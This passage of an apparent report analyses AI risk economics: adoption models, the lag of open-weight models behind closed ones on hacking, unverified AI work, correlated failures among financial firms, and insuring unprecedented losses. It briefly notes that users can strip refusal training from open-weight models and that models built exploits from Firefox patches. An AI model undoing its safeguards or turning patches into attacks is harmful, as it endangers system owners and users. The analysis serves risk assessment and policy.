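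With invented values of p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, adoption starts at only 2% of eventual users a year because there is nobody to copy. Once half have adopted, the rate is (0.02 + 0.2) × 0.5, or 11% a year. At 90% adoption, the rate falls to 3.8% a year because few people are left to join. Cumulative adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

Bass wanted to forecast sales, so in his equation each user affects other people only by encouraging them to buy. Harm to others needs a separate calculation. Suppose one user in a million wants to cause a disaster with an AI system, and each such person has an independent 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. Ten million users would include ten such people, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6% a year. With 100 million users it would be 63%, even if the system were no more capable. If hostile users adopt earlier than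 others, much of the risk arises while only a small share of eventual users have adopted.

In Bass's equation, F, the share of potential adopters who have adopted the product, can never fall, because the model assumes that nobody gives the product up. This hardly matters for a forecast of refrigerator sales, but whether people can stop using a technology matters a great deal when it may turn out to be harmful.

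### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that adopted it may then be unable to return to the old one. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

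The old and new technologies have qualities Q_O and Q_N, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new one suits it. With probability μ, a disaster will eventually happen, in which case it arrives at a hazard rate λ. From then on, sector i suffers damage of δᵢQ_N a year for as long as it uses the new technology. The main case assumes that this damage is at least as large as the sector's output, so every sector that can return to the old technology does, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to.

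Every quiet year is mildly good news. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is still to come changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If it starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, it falls to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and to 3.3% after 40.

A planner with discount rate ρ should adopt the new technology in sector i once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the current yearly gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output from then on, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly sum that grows at the rate g into a present value.

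Sectors with little potential for damage meet the condition first. Others follow as μ falls and the new technology's quality rises relative to the old one's. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, η at one half and the initial probability of disaster at 20%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and both technologies start at the same quality. The formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

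| Years from the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Faster improvement in the technology brings the first adoptions forward, but after about 22 years it holds adoption back because damage grows along with the technology. When that growth is close to the discount rate, damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. At a 4% discount rate, a net loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%.

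This paradox is the model's best-known result, but it is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, the planner reaches full adoption after about 32 years with the faster technology and 36 with the slower one, and adoption of the faster one is ahead throughout. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth must eventually lower the level of damage a planner will accept, but at a 5% discount rate this would happen only decades after every sector had adopted the technology. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, the technology is still worth using after a disaster, and faster growth then speeds up adoption.

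The other inputs are only slightly better supported. The initial 20% is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. The range of damages and the one-in-two chance of being stuck are assumptions. The model's structure implies that a planner should adopt AI sector by sector, starting where a mistake would do the least damage, but the number of decades this should take depends on the values chosen for the inputs.

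### When firms choose for themselves

A firm counts only the part of the damage that falls on it, so it adopts too early. In one published example, private damage is the square root of social damage, so firms in a sector that could do damage worth four times its output count only twice its output. At 2.6% growth, a firm adopts after about 29 years, while a social planner, who counts all the damage, adopts after about 40.

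Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so a sector that should adopt last might adopt first. A uniform tax on using the technology delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order. A separate tax for each sector can change it, though the tax may have to be very high. At the start of the numerical example, a firm that ignores damage equal to its own output should pay 36% of that output in tax each year if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 250% if it improves by 3.8%.

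A regulator who cannot calculate such taxes could let low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and bar the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar approach in the EU's AI Act, which treats uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk.

### What delay costs

Delay postpones benefits as well as damage. The model counts those benefits, but several of its assumptions keep the loss from waiting small. One is that the two technologies start out equally good, so the planner loses nothing at first by keeping the old one. With 2.6% growth, adoption would begin immediately and finish after about 33 years instead of 43 if the new technology were 30% better from the start.

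In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. In practice, sales fund research and users discover faults, so the technology might barely improve if a society waited 20 years to adopt it.

The loss from waiting also looks small because the model's economy consists of a single household that lives forever. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, a ten-year delay loses that household only 2% of the new technology's value (1 − exp(−0.002 × 10) ≈ 0.02). With growth of 2.6%, it loses 13%. But someone who dies in the fifth year of waiting for a drug loses the whole benefit. Jones's results on mortality suggest that including such losses could change the answer substantially.

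In the baseline, people learn just as much about the danger however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early use might teach society more, which would favour experiments in a few sectors, or might raise the risk. Which effect dominates probably depends on the harm. People can learn how language models affect pupils over several years only if schools use them. But AISI can test an unreleased model to see whether it breaks into networks.

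Liability is an alternative to delay. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that holding innovators liable after harm occurs works better in many scenarios than restricting them in advance. Liability lets the benefits arrive sooner, but it is limited for the largest harms because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Governments can keep a technology out of hospitals or banks more easily than they can keep it from criminals. Dangerous capabilities spread through their own diffusion process, mainly through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model controls the computers that run it, and so can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls, and users can often undo the training that makes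 the model refuse harmful requests. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, η is then close to 100%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

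For hacking skills alone, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, it did about as well as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives the most recent estimate, six to seven months.

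The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that the data are imperfect. One would expect this result if developers of open models tune them to public tests.

All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. Defenders need to know when open models will match today's best closed ones, and the past lag predicts this only if progress is steady, which it hasn't been. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi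 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was still well below the newest closed models.

Price will probably not slow the spread of capabilities much. At listed prices, AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It costs $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model that did not get as far.

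### Repairs before the capability arrives

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use it. If they fix a constant fraction f of the remaining weak systems each month, the share still exposed after t months is (1 − f)^t. After four months, 66% of the systems are still exposed if defenders fix 10% a month, and 41% if they fix 20% a month.

| Length of the lag | Still exposed if defenders fix 10% a month | Still exposed if defenders fix 20% a month |
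|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 66% | 41% |
| 7 months | 48% | 21% |
| 10 months | 35% | 11% |

Doubling the speed of repairs from 10% to 20% a month achieves as much as lengthening the lag from four months to about eight and a half. Defenders can speed up repairs themselves, but the length of the lag depends on what developers release.

These repair rates are invented, and a constant rate probably overstates how quickly defenders fix systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most attacks exploit known flaws that companies have not yet fixed, because they often have to test a fix first and many fixes require downtime. Some systems will take far longer than others. If defenders fix half of the weak systems at 19% a month and the other half at 1%, the average rate still starts at 10%, but 48% of the systems remain exposed after a year, compared with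 28% if defenders fix all of them at 10% a month. The calculation also leaves out the new flaws that software companies add all the time.

For some attacks, the lag has already ended. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning the fix into an attack used to require rare expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. Epoch AI found that by late October 2026 an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work, turning Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

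The lag still matters for skills that open models lack, which may include breaking into a network as well protected as AISI's. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models match it after six or seven months, defenders have until March or April 2027. That date is little more than a guess, because the frontier has moved unevenly.

### Work that nobody checks

Legitimate users can also create risk if they rely on AI for more work than people can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that competition pushes firms to do this. In its theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The set of tasks AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the set people can afford to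 check. The "Runaway Risk Zone" is the paper's term for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

A firm can profit from using AI without checking its work even when society loses. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent does a job worth $100 for $1, but there is a 1% chance that the result contains a hidden fault that will cause $10,000 of harm, of which $500 falls on the firm. A check that catches every fault costs $60. The firm expects to make $94 without the check ($99 less $5 of expected harm) and $39 with it, so it doesn't check. For society as a whole, the unchecked job produces an expected loss of $1 ($99 less $100 of expected harm), while the checked job produces a gain of $39.

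The firm will pay for a check only if it costs less than $5, the firm's own expected loss. If the check costs $120, nobody gains from running it and society would be better off without the job, but the firm still expects to make $94 from it. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because measured output rises while faulty work accumulates unnoticed.

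Finding people who can check AI's work is expected to get harder over time. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so if those tasks are automated, fewer people will learn how to check it. Experts who record what they know help train the systems that replace them. Using a second AI as the checker adds little protection if it misses the same errors as the first.

The argument depends on verification staying expensive, but some work can already be checked at little cost. Software can fully check a formal mathematical proof, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did well on problems that had reliable tests. Catalini and colleagues observe that early commercial use clustered in tasks such as chat, images and short code, where people can judge the result in seconds. Their claim that the gap is widening comes from assumptions about how the two costs change. Supporting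 it would require data on how much AI work firms use without checking and what happens afterwards.

If they are right, Acemoglu and Lensman's model needs one change, because a year without visible trouble is reassuring only if people would notice a disaster. If people would notice only half of disasters, then after 20 years without visible trouble, the probability that a disaster is coming or has already begun unnoticed would be about 15%, instead of 8.4%. A planner should then adopt the technology more slowly, or pay for more checking so that the absence of visible trouble is better evidence of safety.

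### What adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2025 and 2026, while the question stayed the same, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

Two readings of AI adoption are too few to estimate both p and q in the Bass model. If firms adopt only by copying one another (p = 0), the rise between them implies a q of about 0.38, and half of all firms would be using AI about 3.4 years after the second reading. If firms adopt independently (q = 0), p is about 0.075 and reaching half would take 5.9 years. Both calculations assume that every firm adopts eventually.

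Even a perfect forecast of this share would be of little use for estimating exposure to harm. A bakery that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot and a bank that lets an agent approve payments each count as one firm using AI. The survey question leaves out how much the system does without human approval (its autonomy), what it can read, change or spend (its permissions), and how much depends on the task.

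Suppose 22 of 100 firms use AI, all to draft text, and each has a 1% chance a year of a mistake that costs $10,000. Their expected losses total $2,200 a year. One of them then gives an AI agent control of its payments, which adds a 1% chance a year of losing $5 million. Expected losses rise to $52,200 a year, but the share of firms using AI is still 22%. If another 22 firms had started using AI to draft text instead, the share would have doubled to 44%, but expected losses would have risen by only $2,200.

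Such a survey also doesn't cover criminals or record whether the firms all rely on the same model. Deployment logs could show what the systems are doing and with what permissions, but only the companies that run the systems have those logs.

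## Shared models, concentrated suppliers and contagion

Suppose a hundred firms use AI and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, one firm fails on average, and the chance that all hundred fail is effectively zero. If all hundred run the same model and fail only when that model does, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no firm fails and a 1% chance that they all fail at once.

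Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of appearing, and each firm then has a 50% chance of failing because some have working backups. Each firm's own faults add about another half a percentage point to its risk, so the total is again 1%.

| How the hundred firms fail | Average number of failures | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that 40 or more fail | Chance that firm B fails if firm A does |
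|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | almost zero | 1% |
| Partly from a shared fault | 1 | 40% | 1% | 25% |
| Only from a shared fault | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100% |

When failures share a cause, spreading the risk over more firms hardly helps. If p is each firm's chance of failing, n is the number of firms and c is the correlation between any two firms' failures, the variance of the share that fails is

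p(1 − p) × [c + (1 − c)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks toward zero, leaving c. In the partly shared case c is about 0.25, so the share of firms that fail has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with a hundred firms and 4.9 with ten thousand. If failures are independent, the standard deviation drops from 1 point to 0.1 over the same increase in firms.

The loss may also grow faster than the number of failures. When one payment company fails, its customers can use another, but if forty fail in the same hour, the rest may not be able to handle the extra payments. Contagion can then cause failures at firms that never had the original fault.

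### How one fault reaches many firms

Suppose many investment funds use models that learned from much the same data. The models all misread a headline in the same way, and the funds sell the same shares. The price falls further than the news justifies. Another fund, which doesn't use AI but bought those shares with borrowed money, now has to repay part of its loan, so it sells too. The chain stops if the funds' trades are small compared with the market, or if investors with cash and a different opinion buy at the lower price. It may never start if the models make different mistakes, because some funds then buy while others sell, and their trades offset each other.

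Similar models could also speed up a run on a bank. Suppose a lender to the bank gets back 100 if everyone keeps lending, 90 if it withdraws at once, and 40 if it stays while the others run. If q is the chance that the others run, staying is worth 100 − 60q on average, so the lender withdraws once q is above one sixth. Lenders with similar models may all reach that point in the same minute, which leaves the central bank less chance to step in than if they had different information and reached it at different times. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have warned that AI could shorten a crisis from days to minutes. The same speed could calm a market if the models predict that everyone else will stay.

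Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a company will struggle, so the bank raises its interest rate. The higher payments leave the company short of cash, and it defaults. The next version of the model is trained on data that includes this default and gives similar companies worse scores. This loop is weak if the company can borrow elsewhere or has a long loan at a fixed rate. Some predictions prevent the outcome they forecast, as when a forecast of a shortage leads firms to order more and the shortage never comes.

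Firms that use different models may still depend on the same supplier. Suppose a cloud company installs a faulty update and dozens of banks lose their fraud checks. The banks stop sending payments, and businesses waiting for the money run short, including those that use another cloud. A second supplier or a manual procedure limits the damage only if it doesn't share the fault. Two model suppliers that are each down 1% of the time are down at the same time 0.01% of the time if their outages are independent. If half of each one's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often.

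### Herding, feedback and lost skill

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine similar trades and self-fulfilling predictions in one model of a financial market. Each fund that uses AI estimates an asset's value v as

v + ρη + √(1 − ρ²) × ν,

where η is an error that all the AI systems share and ν is the fund's own error. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how alike the systems are. Averaging over many funds cancels the ν errors but leaves the shared one, which therefore pushes the price p away from v. The price then changes the value itself:

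next period's v = v + β(p − v), plus ordinary growth and news.

If β is 0.28 and the price is 10 below the asset's value, the value falls by 2.8, perhaps because the company now has to pay more to borrow.

The model summarises this loop in one number,

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of investors that use AI and λ′ is the effective price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price. On each round, a fraction r of the previous loss comes back as a new loss. A first loss of $100 therefore grows to 100 × (1 + r + r² + …), or 100/(1 − r). The risk multiplier is 1/(1 − r). It turns $100 into $118 if r is 0.15 and $154 if r is 0.35, and it has no limit as r approaches 1. If β is zero, the multiplier is 1, so in this model herding makes prices more volatile but doesn't start the loop.

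Managers have a reason to follow the consensus, because they may be fired if they depart from it and do badly. As they rely more on AI, their own judgment gets worse, which Meng and Chen call cognitive dependency. Meng and Chen assume that under full reliance on AI, the variance of a human analyst's errors grows by 2% a period, so it doubles after 35 periods. This loss of skill makes the shift to AI hard to reverse. In their simulations, the market takes about eight years to converge on AI and more than fifteen to return after the career pressure is gone.

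Another of the paper's conclusions is that risk accelerates as adoption rises, partly because λ′ falls. This step is doubtful because a lower λ′ means that a given order moves the price less, which should weaken the loop. Traders might respond by placing larger orders, but in the standard model on which this one builds, the larger orders only cancel out the lower price impact. The fall in λ′ is also small, at about 8% under the paper's own formula and reported parameter values if the shared error varies as much as the asset's value does.

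### The data behind the multiplier

Meng and Chen take much of their evidence from the quarterly reports that investment managers file with the US securities regulator. The data cover 10,957 managers and 99.5 million holdings from 2013 to 2024. They estimate ρ by comparing the returns of pairs of funds. The correlation between two AI-using funds' errors is ρ². Subtracting one fund's return from the other's cancels the shared error, so the variance of the difference should be 1 − ρ² times that for two unrelated funds. They find that it is 36% lower, which gives a ρ of 0.6. They estimate β at 0.28 from how long prices stay away from values based on analysts' forecasts, and φ at 0.7 from the trend towards similar portfolios.

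From these numbers they conclude that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, so AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. But the three numbers multiply to only 0.118. The published range requires λ′ to be between 0.34 and 0.78, and λ′ is missing from their list of parameters that data can estimate. If λ′ were 1, the increase would be 13%.

The other inputs are uncertain too. In the paper's own simulation, adoption settles at about 40%, not 70%. With 40% adoption and everything else unchanged, extreme losses increase by 10% to 25%. Meng and Chen acknowledge that β is the least well identified of their parameters, because prices may stay away from analysts' values simply because investors are still learning. This matters because the multiplier disappears if β is zero.

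Portfolios have become somewhat more alike. On a scale where 0 means no holdings in common and 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The growth of a few giant technology companies could explain part of the increase. The paper checks for the effects of index funds and very large companies, and describes its evidence that AI is a cause as only suggestive.

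A sharper test compares calm periods with periods of stress. If funds fail together because they borrowed too much, their returns should spread out in a crisis as some sell faster than others. Among funds that mention AI in their filings, this spread rose by only 8% under stress, compared with 41% among the other funds. That fits the idea of shared errors, but the data include few crises, and quarterly reports can't show what happens within a day. The paper's figures for how fast prices fall during a crash come from its model, not from trading records.

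Meng and Chen compare their multiplier of 18% to 54% with the extra capital of up to 2.5% that regulators can require of banks when credit is booming. But the capital requirement is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, while the multiplier is a percentage increase in the losses the bank would have had anyway. If a severe crisis cost a bank 4% of those assets, the multiplier would add between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, which would still be a large effect if the multiplier is right.

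### A stress test for shared errors

Ordinary stress tests measure how a bank would cope with a recession or a fall in house prices. The paper proposes a test in which a regulator gives every firm's AI the same extreme error and measures how similar the responses are. The regulator then adds the second-round losses as falling prices feed back into values, and requires more capital from firms whose models are highly correlated. Between tests, the regulator tracks an index equal to φ × ρ × β.

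At the paper's values the index is 0.118. Because the index leaves out λ′, that result is compatible with any multiplier from 1.18 to 1.54. Comparing responses seems more useful than the index because it would measure how alike the models in use are, which the paper has to infer from quarterly returns.

Meng and Chen also simulate possible remedies. When they lower ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 and adjust adoption accordingly, the multiplier falls from 1.52 to 1.08. Limiting how far managers may rely on AI cuts volatility by 26%. Slowing trading makes matters worse, because the fast AI traders withdraw and the slower ones cannot replace them. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but the last one suggests that slower markets are not always safer.

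### Why capital doesn't work for AI agents

Banks split the expected loss on a loan into three parts: the probability of default, the share of the money that a default would destroy, and the amount outstanding (the exposure). A 2% chance of default, a 40% loss and a $10 million loan give an expected loss of $80,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same method to AI agents, which take actions instead of only making predictions. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the views are their own. For an agent,

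expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how much the agent can affect. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance a month of corrupting every account it can reach, at a cost of $20 an account. With access to 50,000 accounts, the expected harm is $1,000 a month. With access to five million, it is $100,000, although the model is no more likely to make a mistake.

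Safeguards on agents don't add up the way bank capital does. A bank holds capital, which is its shareholders' money, to absorb losses larger than expected. An extra $1 million of capital covers an extra $1 million of losses, whatever caused them. But a record of an agent's actions, a limit on its permissions and a way to reverse its payments each protect against different harms, so keeping more records can't make up for a missing limit on permissions. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure an agent's risk by the combinations of safeguards that would make it acceptable, rather than by a sum of money.

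Money also cannot undo an irreversible harm, such as publishing private data. There is a proof that no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention for such harms, but it assumes that a review cannot stop the action in time. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can publish a database in a second, but not if a person has to approve the action first. Capital would still have some use, since it could compensate victims and give the firm's owners more to lose.

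When many agents share one model, Nagaraj and Lee find a minimum level of extreme loss that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. This minimum plays the same role as c in the formula for the hundred firms. Faults may also pass from agent to agent. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of five in total. At 0.5 it reaches two, and above 1 it may spread through much of the system. Restricting which agents can communicate slows this spread, but doesn't help with a fault that all of them had from the start.

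A shared model is also a more attractive target. Suppose an attack costs $10 million to develop and earns $200,000 from each firm that uses the model. The attacker loses $6 million if 20 firms use the model and makes $10 million if 100 do. Concentration can therefore raise the chance of an attack as well as its size. Each firm spends too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to the other firms.

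The monograph concludes that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Suppose the hundred firms are split equally among four independent models, each with a 1% chance of failing. On average one firm still fails, but a fault in one model brings down 25 firms instead of 100. The chance that some model fails rises from 1% to about 4%. If the three additional models are less reliable, with a 2% chance of failing each, the average rises to 1.75 firms. Diversity is worth the more frequent failures only if losing a hundred firms at once is sufficiently worse than losing 25 on four separate occasions. Nagaraj and Lee cannot settle that, because their numbers are illustrative and they leave calibration as an open problem.

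### When the supplier is also a competitor

Concentration may increase because suppliers have a reason to weaken their own customers. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI model while competing with the applications built on it. The company can give these rivals a slower service or fewer features than its own application gets. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. The difference in quality that maximises the company's profit is

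{αms_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q}/γ.

The first term is the profit from customers who switch to the company's own application. It rises with the model's importance to an application's quality (α) and the company's profit margin (m). It also depends on the market shares of the company's application (s_U) and of a typical rival (s). The second term is the income lost when rivals leave. Here p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to quality, and q is the quality the rival gets. The cost of providing quality is γ.

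Foreclosure is therefore profitable when the company earns a lot from its own application and little from selling access. The company may also treat rivals well until they have built their products around its model and switching has become expensive, then lower the quality of their access. Software that makes it easy to switch models weakens this incentive, because badly treated customers can leave.

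Using public data from April 2026, the paper estimates a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson warns that these figures rank companies by their incentives and do not estimate how much any of them discriminates. The warning is necessary because readers can't reproduce the 0.27. With the values listed for Google, the formula gives at most about 0.05, whatever the market shares. Even the order of Google and OpenAI depends on market shares, because α × m is higher for OpenAI (0.375) than for Google (0.32).

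The economic model has only one supplier, which never breaks down, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of simultaneous failure. It does show why competition may fail to reduce dependence on the supplier. If foreclosure drives out rival applications, their users may switch to the supplier's own application, and an outage would then affect both the AI model and the application.

### What central banks and regulators report

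The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, now treats shared technology as a serious danger. In an August 2026 letter, its chair warned about both frontier AI and a disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey asked firms in the letter to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once. According to Seers (2026), in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*, Bailey also said that dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole system.

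The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms about AI every two years, which gives some idea of this dependence. The latest results are in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), and the earlier ones are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
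| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest providers' share of model relationships | 44% | 54% |

The trend is less certain than it appears in the table. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 findings come from 105 firms. As with the US adoption survey, the shares also do not measure how much depends on each relationship.

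In the global survey behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The shares total 183%, so the average firm uses almost two of the four suppliers. A second supplier could serve as a backup, unless the firm uses one for customer service and the other for writing code and can't swap them. The three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of the firms, so even firms that use different models may share a cloud provider.

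The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 2026) reports that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on a single provider. These outages are real examples of one fault affecting many firms. But the Bank's report says that the UK financial system has been resilient and that market shocks have spread little so far.

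The Bank describes another route for contagion that doesn't require any AI system to fail. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies have built up more than $4 trillion of AI-related financial exposure. If investors came to expect lower profits from AI, some of these companies' financing could come under strain. Lenders would take losses, and might then charge more for similar projects or refuse to fund them. Bailey also warns in his letter that AI companies and data-centre operators increasingly invest in one another, which could deepen a fall in the market, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). Some of the same companies run the clouds that banks depend on, so a financial shock and a loss of service could start at the same company.

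### Do prompts, data and people keep firms apart?

Two firms that use the same model can still make different decisions, because each gives the model its own instructions and its own customers' data, and often a person decides what to do with the answer. If these differences are large enough, a count of shared suppliers greatly overstates the risk of a shared error.

The evidence on human control supports this argument. According to Lewis Silkin, 80% of the UK firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to trade, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. In June, the FSB proposed voluntary guidelines under which a person would have to approve the riskiest actions, such as large transactions (Reuters, *FSB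 urges banks to rein in AI agents*, 2026).

Human review helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a shared fault produces the same bad recommendation at a hundred firms. If each firm's reviewer has an independent 80% chance of noticing, about 20 firms act on it. If the recommendation is convincing enough to fool most experts, nearly all the firms may act on it. Reviewers who have come to rely on AI are probably more likely to miss such an error, so the protection could weaken over time even if the rules stay the same.

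There is less evidence on prompts and data. Managers' portfolios have an average similarity of 0.100, so most hold quite different investments. But funds with different portfolios can sell the same asset on the same day, and the 36% lower spread in returns suggests that AI-using funds have something in common. If different prompts and data lowered ρ from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, Meng and Chen's range for the increase in extreme losses would fall from 18–54% to 8–21%. Researchers could measure this effect directly by giving several firms' systems the same cases and counting how often they make the same mistake.

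Using different prompts doesn't protect firms from a supplier outage, because the model can't respond to any of them. People can take over only if the firm still has enough staff who know how to do the work, and a second supplier helps only if the firm can switch to it. UK firms described many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider.

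## Estimating losses that have no precedent

An insurer that covers a bank against cloud outages can look up how often cloud services have failed and what the failures cost. There is no such record for an AI system that kills a million people. Insurers, regulators and economists still need a figure for such losses, so they have to rely on surveys, forecasts or written scenarios.

### Frequency times severity

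Insurers usually treat losses as separate events. If N events happen in a given period and each has its own cost Z, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

If λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average cost of one, the expected loss is λξ a year. An insurer that has recorded N losses over T years estimates λ as N/T and ξ as the average of those losses. A haulage firm whose drivers have 40 accidents a year, at $5,000 each, can expect to lose $200,000 a year.

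If a disaster has never happened, its estimated frequency is zero, and its estimated severity (total losses divided by the number of events) is undefined because both numbers are zero. A record with no events rules out only high frequencies. If events occur at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Four years without an AI catastrophe are therefore strong evidence only against rates above about 0.75 a year, and even weaker evidence about systems that didn't exist during those years.

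A few disasters would give only a rough estimate of how often they occur. After N events, the typical error in the estimated frequency is about 1/√N of the frequency itself, so an insurer needs some 25 events to bring the typical error down to 20%. At a rate of 2% a year, that takes about 1,250 years.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 2% chance each year, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the true probability could be up to ten times lower or higher, the expected loss ranges from $0.2 billion to $20 billion. If the cost could also be wrong by a factor of ten, the range runs from $20 million to $200 billion, which is too wide for setting a premium.

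Someone who thinks that 0.2%, 2% and 20% are equally likely should use their average, 7.4%, rather than the middle value, and expect to lose $7.4 billion a year. Nine tenths of that sum comes from the 20% estimate, so the expected loss depends mostly on how much weight one gives the highest estimate.

### Asking the experts

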